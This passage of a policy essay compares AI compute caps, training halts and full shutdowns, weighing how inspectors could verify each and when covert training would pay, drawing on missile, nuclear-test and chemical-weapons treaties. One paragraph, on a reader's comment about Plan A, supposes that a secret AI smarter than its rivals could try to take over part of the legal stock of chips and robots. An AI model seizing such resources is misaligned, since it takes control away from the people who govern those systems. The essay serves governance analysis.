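The main reply to the objection about records is that halts differ. The table compares the evidence available under each rule.

| Evidence | Graduated cap | Halt that allows inference | Full shutdown |
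|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registers | Yes | Yes | Only a record of stored or destroyed chips |
| Logs from declared sites | Training and inference | Inference and small approved runs | None |
| Current data on normal training | Yes | Only for small runs | None |
| Staff who might report cheating | Training teams and data-centre staff | Data-centre staff and some former training teams | Guards and former staff |
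| Companies with a permit to lose | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | Only where chips remain |

Under a halt that allows inference, inspectors would lose most of the evidence about training itself but keep nearly everything else. They would lose much more under a full shutdown. Data centres that stay open give inspectors a reason to be there every day, and once the last one closed, inspectors would rely much more on satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues think states can't reliably learn the details of what their rivals compute using only methods that don't need the other side's cooperation, such as satellite images and espionage.

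Some versions of a halt would stop the use of AI systems as well as their training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for MIRI, defines a halt as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems, which might last for decades. If states applied this to the models that companies already sell, many inference sites would close, and inspectors would lose access to the sites' logs and staff. The agenda leaves open which computing power governments should monitor afterwards. MIRI's later draft treaty settles both points by letting existing models run on monitored chips.

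A full shutdown would make one part of the accounting easier. Nuclear inspectors find it much simpler to count sealed fuel rods than to measure plutonium flowing through a plant. Similarly, chip inspectors could seal switched-off chips in storage, check the serial numbers and return a few times a year to see that the seals are intact. But once owners had destroyed their chips, inspectors would have nothing left to count, and no company would be filing the reports that might reveal chips missing from the original declaration.

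## Does a halt make cheating pay more?

A state considering a secret training run will weigh the possible gain against the chance of being caught. Critics of a halt argue that the gain grows when everyone else stops training, because one hidden cluster could then put its owner ahead of the rest of the world. If they are right, inspectors would have to catch cheats more reliably under a halt than under a cap, even though they would be looking for smaller clusters.

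### When cheating pays

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) began the economic study of lawbreaking with a comparison that also fits treaties. Let p be the chance that others discover the violation, G what the cheat gains if they don't, and L what it loses if they do. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

An agreement therefore deters cheating only if p is greater than G ÷ (G + L). The units don't matter, only the ratio of gain to loss. With the loss fixed at 10, the formula gives these results:

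| Gain from undiscovered cheating | Chance of discovery that deters it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 75% |

If a halt raised the gain from 2 to 10, inspectors would have to be three times as likely to find the violation. States could compensate by threatening a larger loss. If they raised it to 20, a 33% chance of discovery would be enough. The loss might include trade sanctions, attacks on the cheat's data centres and the end of its lawful AI business. But a full shutdown would already have ended that business. If the business accounted for 4 of the original loss of 10, the loss would fall to 6, and deterring a gain of 10 would take a 63% chance of discovery.

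The formula assumes that a state caught cheating keeps none of its gain. But a finished model is easy to copy, so a state caught late might keep much of its advantage. If it kept half and the loss was 10, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would barely change for a gain of 2, from 17% to 18%, but would rise from 50% to 67% for a gain of 10. If the state kept everything, only certain discovery could deter a gain of 10. Inspectors therefore have to find a violation sooner when it is worth more.

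Nobody can measure G or L for AI, and the relevant p is the cheating government's own estimate. Inspectors therefore can't use the model to calculate how good they need to be, but they can use it to identify which features of a halt or a cap make their job harder.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

In a year at half speed, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 160 times MIRI's limit for one run, but only about a sixth of a 10^27 ceiling and about a third of 5 × 10^26, the largest training run that anyone estimated in 2025.

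The factor of 160 overstates what the cheater would gain. MIRI's limit applies to new models, but a secret model would have to compete with the best ones already in use. Under a halt that allows inference, those would be models companies trained before the halt, while a cap would also allow newer and probably better ones. If states deleted their models in a full shutdown, a secret model would have no competition.

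| Rule | Strongest lawful competitor | H100s that could match its training compute in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown that deletes existing models | None | No minimum |
| Halt that allows inference | A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP before the halt | 32,000 |
| Cap at 10^27 FLOP | A model trained with up to 10^27 FLOP | 64,000 |

By this measure, a cheat would need half as many chips under the halt as under the cap, although the two training limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The 10,000 hidden H100s would take about three years to match the old model and about six to match the newest model the cap allows. Companies have probably trained larger models since 2025, which would raise the three-year figure for a halt that began now.

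However, a halt most clearly increases the reward for cheating if the cheat already has a copy of the strongest old model and spends its hidden compute on improving that model instead of starting from nothing. A tenth of the original training compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which 3,200 H100s could perform in a year. Nobody knows how much better the model would become. Under the MIRI draft, no competitor could lawfully respond, because the draft bans changes to existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Under a cap, competitors could apply for a licence to do the same thing, so the secret improvement might be worth very little.

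A halt also preserves the lead of the country whose companies own the best models, because countries that are behind can't lawfully catch up. A lagging country therefore has more to gain from a secret training run than the leader does, unless it can buy access to the leader's models. Under a cap, it could lawfully train up to the same ceiling as the leader.

### Competitors that keep improving

AI Futures Project developed the argument about moving competitors in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China declare their chips and stop all training for a while, then let it resume if companies publish their algorithms. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group calls the alternative, a complete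 and lasting pause, Plan S.

In the online discussion, a reader asked why the governments in the scenario don't go further and destroy many of the existing chips, the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader expected that if the agreement then collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to train advanced models again. A member of the group replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But the member added that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs, the chips most AI runs on, "doesn't really confer much geostrategic advantage" under Plan A, but might after such a shutdown.

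In the reply's scenario, talks about restarting AI have stalled by 2040. The covert project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. Nobody else has advanced AI to counter it. The group member didn't think the comparison was obvious either way.

Under Plan A, the same project would be tiny compared with its lawful competitors. The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with about half of them doing AI research. A project with 100,000 chips would have 0.1% of that research capacity. The covert Chinese project in one of the scenario's branches has about 500,000 chips, or 0.5%. Rodriguez and Cox report the scenario's conclusion that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

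This depends on progress coming mainly from computing power. A covert project can copy a published algorithm, but it can't copy a competitor's chips. In a reply to a reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, a member of the group gives this as the reason the plan deliberately expands computing power while holding back better algorithms. If a breakthrough made chips much less important, the open research would help the cheat. *AI 2040* describes companies getting close to an AI that learns on the job from little data, and calls the discovery "a huge gift" to any covert project. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter replies that breakthroughs which work with far less computing power than the leading models use have been rare. Such a breakthrough may therefore be unlikely in any one year, but it is more likely over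 a plan that lasts more than a decade.

The argument that lawful competitors keep advancing is weaker for the compute caps in the other proposals than for Plan A, under which lawful computing power keeps growing. A fixed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is only twice the largest run estimated in 2025, so lawful developers would soon reach it. They could still improve their algorithms and refine their models, but a covert project with more than 64,000 H100s could train a larger model within a year than anyone could train lawfully. Cheating would then be worthwhile for the same reason as under a halt, though it would take many more chips. States could raise the ceiling to keep lawful models ahead, but that would allow the more powerful models the cap was supposed to prevent.

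The reader who suggested destroying the chip industry also disputed how much a covert project would gain. Most ways of turning a better AI into power involve building robots, weapons and more chips, which would be conspicuous in a world that had given up advanced computing. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secret AI smarter than the others could try to take over part of an enormous legal stock of chips and robots. The reader also thought that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, so a hidden cluster would wear out with no factory to make replacements. On that assumption, 10,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP before they failed, which is less than a single training run at the cap.

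The same reader put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70%, and expected other states to bomb it. Under the formula, a p of 70% deters any gain up to 2.3 times the loss. That would deter cheating even for a large prize if the threat of bombing were credible. But the 70% is one person's guess, and it depends on governments staying as determined for decades as they were when they destroyed their own chip industries.

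### Would a frightened state still cheat?

Governments would probably agree to a halt only if they feared advanced AI, and that fear might also make them unwilling to build it in secret. The reader made this argument too, and expected neither the United States nor China to try. Another participant disagreed, arguing from game theory that if both governments believed AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still have a reason to exceed it.

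Suppose a slightly more capable AI brings the same benefits and dangers to two countries, with a net effect of c on each. It also gives an advantage, a, to the country that builds it, at the other country's expense. When the two negotiate, these advantages cancel out, so they set the limit where c is zero, the point at which further progress would start to hurt them both. At that limit, a country that takes one more small step alone gains c + a, which equals a because c is zero. Greater fear of AI's dangers makes c reach zero earlier, which lowers the limit, but a country that cheats at the limit still gains a.

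Fear makes large violations less attractive. Further above the limit, c becomes negative, and a self-interested cheat stops when the danger to itself equals its advantage. If governments believed that going slightly over the limit could kill everyone, c would fall so steeply that no advantage could make up for it. The model also leaves out honour. A third participant thought that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them, although a suspicious rival couldn't rely on this.

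Models already in use were trained with far more compute than MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so exceeding it slightly is neither dangerous nor profitable. The incentive to cheat starts well above the limit, around the point where a secret model could do something existing ones can't.

### How long a cheat would need

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to react if Iran broke the rules. Drafters of an AI agreement could set a similar minimum breakout time. They would estimate how long a well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted AI to a dangerous one, and set limits that leave others enough time to react.

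The main reason to set a low limit is that progress in AI helps to produce more of it. Enriched uranium does nothing to enrich the next kilogram, but a better model can help researchers write the code and run the experiments for its successor. The last part of the way to a dangerous AI could therefore be the fastest. Suppose a cheat has to go through five stages that take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the margin disappears:

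| Stages between the limit and danger | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 months |
| 4 | 15 months |
| 3 | 7 months |
| 2 | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 month |

AI Futures Project's estimates point the same way. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the group thinks that without an agreement only two months would separate an AI that outperforms the best human experts from superintelligence. Partly because this gap is so short, the group opposes publishing the parameters of the leading models, which a covert project could use as a starting point.

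A proposal from September 2026 aims for a breakout time of two to three years. Estimates of AI progress are very uncertain, so this target is meant to leave at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. States could reach the target by limiting chips as well as models, so an agreement that permitted a stronger model but half as many chips might leave the same breakout time. The proposal also leaves open deleting the strongest existing models, since a halt that kept them would give every cheater a good starting point.

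A longer breakout time also increases the chance of discovery. If inspectors, spies and informants together have a 20% chance each year of finding a covert project, the chance that they will have found it is 20% after one year, 49% after three and 67% after five. In the earlier example, deterring a gain of 2 needed a 17% chance of discovery, which would take about ten months to reach at this rate. A gain of 10 needed 50%, which would take just over three years. A halt that raised the gain from 2 to 10 would therefore have to make the project take almost four times as long to deter cheating equally well.

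A cap lets competitors keep advancing, so a cheat gains less of a lead than under a halt. But a cap also brings everyone closer to dangerous AI, so a cheat needs less time to reach it. Deleting the strongest models would give inspectors more time but make a secret model more valuable. Governments that mainly fear a rival's dominance should care most about the size of the lead, while those that mainly fear losing control of AI should care most about how long a cheat needs to reach dangerous AI.

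Another reason to be wary of a long halt is that, according to hardlyworking1's summary, AI Futures Project thinks a complete pause would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that the risk of a secret project succeeding grows the longer the pause lasts. The 20% example partly counters this, because inspectors also benefit from more time. In that example, a project has only an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years. But the calculation assumes that each year brings a fresh chance of finding the project. If a state had hidden its chips well enough that the usual methods couldn't reveal them, the tenth year of searching might add almost nothing to the first.

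### Fewer weapons, more inspection

Arms-control specialists faced a similar problem with deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1961) that inspection must become more thorough as the permitted number of weapons falls. If two countries may each keep 1,000 missiles, hiding 20 more increases a country's force by 2%. If each may keep 20, hiding 20 more doubles its force. If they have agreed to keep none, a country that hides 20 is the only one of the two with missiles.

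Wiesner's argument calls for the strictest inspection at zero missiles, and the AI equivalent of zero is a full shutdown that deletes the models, not a ban on training at a very low threshold. The threshold restricts only new models, so a halt that allows inference leaves every country with the models it already has and resembles a freeze at the current number of missiles. A cap would let the permitted forces grow for a while, which makes a hidden stock of a given size less important.

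The comparison with missiles has a weakness that counts against all three rules. A country with 1,000 well-protected missiles can retaliate even if its enemy has hidden 20 more, so the hidden ones change little. Having an AI model does not protect a country in this way against a rival with a better one. If the better model also speeds up research on its successor, a small lead could grow, and a state might be able to safely overlook a smaller share of computing power than it could of missiles.

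In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Thomas Schelling, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on conflict, pointed out that countries that had given up their nuclear weapons would still know how to build them. He expected them to keep plans for rebuilding quickly and for attacking each other's nuclear facilities first, so any crisis could set off a race.

His concern was open rearmament, which even the best inspectors can't prevent. A halt that allows inference would be vulnerable to it because the chips stay in place. A government could expel the inspectors, reconnect the fast cables and start training. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Everyone would see it happen, and rivals with their own chips could do the same. Destroying the chips and the factories would prevent this for years, which is the strongest argument for a full shutdown.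 But a covert cluster would then be the only quick way to resume training, so it would be worth more.

A plan that lets lawful computing power grow reduces the value of a covert cluster but makes open rearmament more dangerous. Tom Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan pauses software improvements from about 2030, while total computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He calculates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, AI systems would improve one another 25 times faster than if there had been no agreement, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. One reader replied that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, take a fixed time however many chips there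 are. The figures are therefore probably too high, though it is hard to dispute that the extra computing power would speed up improvement.

Plan A's answer, as hardlyworking1 describes it, is for China to build its new data centres in Canada and the United States to build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, each country would expect its rival to seize the data centres within its reach, and would destroy its own chips there first. This lowers one term in the deterrence formula, the gain from leaving the agreement, but only if both sides believe the chips would be destroyed. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that a version of the plan that limited computing power instead of algorithms would avoid Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce.

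Inspectors don't need to catch every violation to prevent a dangerous one. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator, told the Senate that the United States would consider verification of a treaty banning medium-range missiles effective if it could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations, even when they posed no immediate risk.

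A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break MIRI's ban but hardly matter by Nitze's standard, since it would use 1/250 of the compute of the largest run estimated in 2025. Training a rival to the model from that 2025 run from scratch would matter, but doing so within a year would take 32,000 H100s, a cluster large enough that satellites might find it. Improving a copy of the 2025 model might also matter, and 3,200 H100s could be enough for that. The number of chips needed for a significant violation therefore depends less on MIRI's threshold than on which finished models a cheat can obtain.

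## What do arms treaties show about bans and limits?

The missile treaty that Nitze defended with his standard of military significance nearly limited missiles instead of banning them. Governments have also had to choose between a ban and a limit for nuclear tests, and they have banned biological and chemical weapons with very different inspection arrangements. The relevant points for AI are what inspectors had to measure in each case and which lawful activities made that difficult.

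### One hundred warheads or none

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that threatened Western Europe and much of Asia. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in October 1986 that each country could keep 100 warheads on missiles of this class. As Time described the plan, both would remove their missiles from Europe and keep the 100 warheads elsewhere. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted an American proposal to eliminate the missiles worldwide, and that agreement became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

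American officials rewrote their inspection plan within weeks of the proposed missile treaty changing from a limit of 100 warheads to a ban. They said a ban would be much simpler to verify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* (August 1987). Under the limit, each country would have stationed inspectors at the other's missile factories and followed the missiles from there to their bases. The United States dropped that demand because a ban would require the factories to be dismantled, and it asked for far fewer surprise inspections.

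The arithmetic supports the officials. A limit of 100 warheads would have allowed the Soviet Union 33 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. If a satellite had photographed one on a road, analysts would have needed to know where the others were at that moment to tell whether it was one of the 33 allowed. Under a ban, the existence test would have applied, and the photograph alone would have shown a violation.

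The officials also had other reasons to like the argument. The United States had proposed in 1981 to eliminate these missiles, and its allies wanted this too. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, recalled in a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China pressed Moscow to accept a worldwide ban. They pointed out that "zero was easier to verify than some finite number", but said less about not wanting to be targets of the SS-20s that a limit would have left in Asia.

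Nitze's version is more convincing because it made his next job harder. In December 1987 he was also working on START, a treaty to limit long-range missiles. In a speech reprinted in the CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said START would need more extensive factory monitoring and inspections of suspicious sites because it would set numerical limits instead of a ban.

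The ban still needed a great deal of inspection. In September 1987, Reagan called the American plan the most stringent of any arms-control agreement in history (Reagan Library, 1987). Each side carried out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years and sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles.

### The missile that looked like a banned one

By the time the treaty was signed in December, it again provided for inspectors at a factory gate. The Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, at the Votkinsk plant where it had assembled SS-20s. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), the first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside. The Soviet Union could have hidden an SS-20 inside an SS-25's canister.

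The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history of the inspections, describes how American inspectors monitored the plant. Up to 30 of them could watch its gates day and night for up to 13 years, but they couldn't go inside. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to carry a banned missile. The best clue was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the banned SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the permitted SS-25. An X-ray machine could measure the difference through the canister. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened.

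The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep permanent inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in each other's country. Both would lose that right if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled the banned ones. The inspectors were there because the Soviet Union kept building the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20, and the ban alone did not require them.

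Soviet commanders planned to move SS-25s into some former SS-20 bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how inspectors checked the missiles there. An SS-25 had one warhead and an SS-20 had three, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases for reference. On later visits, inspectors measured the closed canisters, and if a reading differed from the reference by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister.

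The X-ray machine for scanning missiles at Votkinsk came into use almost 21 months after American inspectors arrived. The inspectors arrived in July 1988, but engineers only finished installing the machine in January 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials then raised objections about data storage, operating procedures and radiation safety. In March they sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. Inspectors looked inside one canister and examined the other two railcars by hand. The US Secretary of State protested, experts from both sides spent five days at the plant, and the machine was in use by the end of the month.

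A training halt that allows inference would create the same problem at declared data centres. Inspectors would have to tell a permitted activity from a banned one in the same building, and they would have to rely on cruder checks until the equipment worked. Their task would be easier than at Votkinsk in one way, because training and inference differ in network traffic by a factor of 100,000 or more, while the missiles differed by 20 centimetres. But a data centre with its fast links still connected could pass inspection and start training a model within hours by loading different software, which could not turn an SS-25 into an SS-20.

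Negotiators could also ban weapons that inspectors might confuse with the prohibited ones. The INF Treaty covered ground-launched cruise missiles without nuclear warheads because inspectors couldn't easily tell them from nuclear ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles*, the former Pentagon official Richard Perle complained that this deprived American commanders of an accurate conventional weapon. An administration official replied that allowing such missiles would have been "a verification nightmare". A full AI shutdown would similarly give up inference so that inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish it from training.

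In the START talks, the United States first proposed banning mobile long-range missiles, which are hard to find. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the United States would reconsider if someone solved the verification problem. The 1991 treaty allowed the missiles, but with a lower cap, an identifying mark on each missile and inspectors at factory gates. Governments that wanted to keep the weapon accepted the extra inspection.

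### What the missile ban could not find

Inspecting the sites the Soviet Union had declared could not show whether its starting number was correct. It declared 650 SS-20s. A newspaper report in the CIA file says the CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600, then raised their estimate to 700. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought there were 1,000 to 1,200, and a draft joint estimate was 950. If the joint estimate was right, the Soviet Union could have kept 300 missiles with 900 warheads, nine times what the 1986 plan would have allowed. A limit would have left the same doubt as a ban, because it also depended on an honest starting number.

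Nitze conceded that inspectors might miss a hidden missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, might have guaranteed finding every one, and the United States didn't want to give Soviet inspectors that right. He argued that hidden missiles would soon lose their value because the Soviet Union couldn't test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. By contrast, the owner of a hidden AI model can test it on the hardware that runs it, and the model doesn't wear out.

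Cheating on the INF Treaty eventually came through an exception that let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher at the banned distances if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says that Russia tested a new ground-based missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then below 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either kind of test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon. Russia repeatedly denied the violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019 (National Security Archive, 2019).

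A developer could exploit a cap, or the monitored tier of the MIRI draft, in much the same way by splitting one training run into several legal ones.

### Measuring a nuclear test, or only detecting it

The first attempt to ban all nuclear tests failed partly over the number of inspections. In the early 1960s, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website *War on the Rocks*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not seismologists' estimates, and the Soviet side also had to consider how much the inspectors might spy.

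As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70 events a year looked suspicious, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Seven inspections would have had a 68% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have had a 37% chance. If only one event was a test, the chances would have been 10% and 4%. Seven inspections would therefore have been much better than three at catching a series of tests, but neither number was likely to catch a single one.

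The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which governments could detect with their own instruments. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit for underground tests of 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Detecting a large test was now easy, but they had to measure how large it was. Seismologists estimate the power of an explosion, its yield, from the strength of the seismic waves:

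magnitude = a + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. If the Americans set *a* too low by 0.3, they would overestimate the size of a Soviet test by a factor of about 2.5, and a legal 150-kiloton test would look like a 375-kiloton one.

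During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly said the Soviet Union was probably exceeding the limit, while many seismologists thought the Soviet tests were within it. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site by lowering a cable into the ground near the bomb and timing how fast the shock wave crushed it. The treaty took effect in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on rules for such measurements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* shows that American officials were still raising questions about Russian compliance with the treaty decades later.

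Under a compute cap, the equivalent of *a* would be the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses. The 1988 experiment suggests that the parties would do more to settle disputes about this share by measuring some known runs together, at each other's sites, than by doing further calculations.

A ban on all nuclear tests removes the need to estimate yield, since any nuclear explosion is a violation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force, but its network of monitoring stations is operating. It recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, which was probably below one kiloton.

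Very small nuclear tests can still escape detection. A state can also muffle a test by setting the bomb off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. In 1966 American scientists reduced the signal of a small explosion in a Mississippi salt dome by a factor of about 70. With the same reduction, a one-kiloton test would look like an explosion of 14 tonnes. A state would have to dig the cavity secretly and keep radioactive gas from leaking, so success is far from certain.

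The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was hard to verify for large tests, and the complete ban was hard to verify for small ones. A 200-kiloton test would have obviously violated the ban, but under the limit it led to years of argument. A test of a few tonnes was lawful under the limit, so only the ban required finding it. Similarly, inspectors would struggle to show that an AI training run exceeded a cap, and to find the small runs that a halt bans.

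### A total ban that nobody inspected

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons at any scale. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in civilian institutes that served as cover.

Other governments had reason to be suspicious. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could disprove it without a right to inspect. The West learned the programme's true scale after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

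Inspectors would have had a difficult job even with full access. The convention allows work on dangerous germs for vaccines, medicine and defence, so whether work violates it depends on its purpose as well as on what is in the building. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses of a technology affect arms control, and Daley uses its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos stay in one place and look like nothing else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax, and it may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. Daley adds that talks on an inspection system also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

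The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest historical evidence that a low threshold doesn't by itself make a rule easy to police. Its threshold is effectively zero, yet finding a fermenter doesn't prove a violation, because fermenters also have peaceful uses. A halt on AI training is clearer because inspectors can define training by what the chips do. An AI treaty that banned only training for dangerous purposes would be much more like the biological convention.

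### A ban that an industry helps to verify

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had a similar problem with civilian industry. Ten years earlier Nitze had named the "dual-capable chemical industry" as one of the difficulties in the talks. The drafters handled it by requiring companies to declare what they make, with stricter rules for more dangerous chemicals:

| Example | Lawful use | Rule |
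|---|---|---|
| Sarin, a nerve agent | Medical, research and defensive work | At most one tonne in a whole country, made at a few declared sites |
| Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare production or use above one tonne a year |
| Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics and pesticides | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international inspectorate, visits some of the declared plants. By 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

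The chemical treaty is called a ban, but much of its daily verification is checking quantities of chemicals in a lawful industry. Its tiers resemble those of the MIRI draft.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a worse record against hidden stocks than against declared ones. Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, a former Russian spy was poisoned in the English town of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed Russia. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors spent years finding gaps in what it had declared. The convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

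The chemical and biological weapons treaties are both bans, so the choice between a ban and a limit can't explain why one is easier to verify than the other. The chemical treaty has inspectors and a lawful industry that reports to them. But chemical weapons are also easier to count, which may explain some of the difference. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, while someone with a small vial of bacteria can grow more.

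### Three warnings for AI

Daley's article applies this history to a more modest agreement than a halt or a cap. In his example, the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but may train as much as they like. He thinks both might accept this if they valued being warned of the other's progress. A state that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to join.

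He first warns that inspectors can't easily gather evidence of compliance without also learning secrets. To check the size of a run, they might need to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. From that, they could work out how fast the country can gather computing power and where its bottlenecks are. In the missile negotiations, American officials similarly worried that Soviet inspectors would use factory visits to learn about unrelated technology, and the ban's shorter list of inspections eased that worry. A training halt would have a similar advantage over a cap, since inspectors would rarely see the newest training methods.

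Daley also warns that better monitoring technology can make inspection more intrusive. An AI system that can spot a forbidden run in a site's records could also infer a company's research schedule or a country's military capacity from them. An inspected state has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data in ten years, so it may hand over less as analysis improves. This would affect both a halt and a cap, because even a site that only runs inference would produce records of its capacity, outages and demand.

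The third warning is that governments decide politically how much verification is enough. Decoupling could hide a nuclear test, but opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and treated any chance of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Scientists could narrow the range of reasonable estimates but couldn't say which risks were acceptable.

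This warning counts against a very low threshold. An opponent of a halt at 10^24 FLOP could truthfully say that a few racks of hidden chips might violate it. Supporters would have to reply that such a run would hardly matter, and then explain why the treaty bans it. Fewer hypothetical evasions would sound plausible under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but an opponent could dispute the measurement of every licensed run, as critics disputed measurements of Soviet tests.

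According to Daley, the three problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the doubt strengthens domestic opponents, who demand more access. He suggests designing instruments that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a site complies, and letting the inspected side check the recorded data. He also wants experts to test evasion methods under agreed conditions before governments fix their positions. Scientists took two decades to develop the test ban's monitoring system, which he thinks is too long for AI.

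### Where the comparison holds

The treaties suggest different counterparts for different AI rules:

| Agreement | What inspectors had to establish | What could be mistaken for a violation | Closest AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 warheads each (1986 plan) | How many missiles each side had | The permitted missiles | Graduated cap |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles | Whether any existed | The SS-25 | Halt that allows inference |
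| 150-kiloton test limit | The yield of each large test | Tests just below the limit | Graduated cap |
| Ban on all nuclear tests | Whether an explosion took place | Earthquakes and mining blasts | Search for hidden clusters under a halt |
| Chemical weapons ban | What declared plants made, and how much | Ordinary chemical production | MIRI's draft, with its monitored tier |

The missile and nuclear-test cases support the claim that a ban spares inspectors from measuring amounts, but not the stronger claim that a ban makes everything large a violation. The stronger claim held for the SS-20 only after inspectors could tell it from the SS-25, and it never held for fermenters. Chips are more like the SS-25 than like fermenters, because inspectors can count them and the difference between permitted and banned work leaves physical traces. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military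 AI model will do is the real problem*, no instrument can measure a model's future behavior from outside the way neutron detectors could measure warheads, but computing resources leave a footprint that inspectors could track.

An article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the methods of counting and capping weapons don't fit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the industry behind it. This is a good objection to a treaty on AI in general, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, which need equipment that states can count. The chemical weapons treaty also shows that states can regulate a general-purpose industry, though less reliably than they can regulate missiles.

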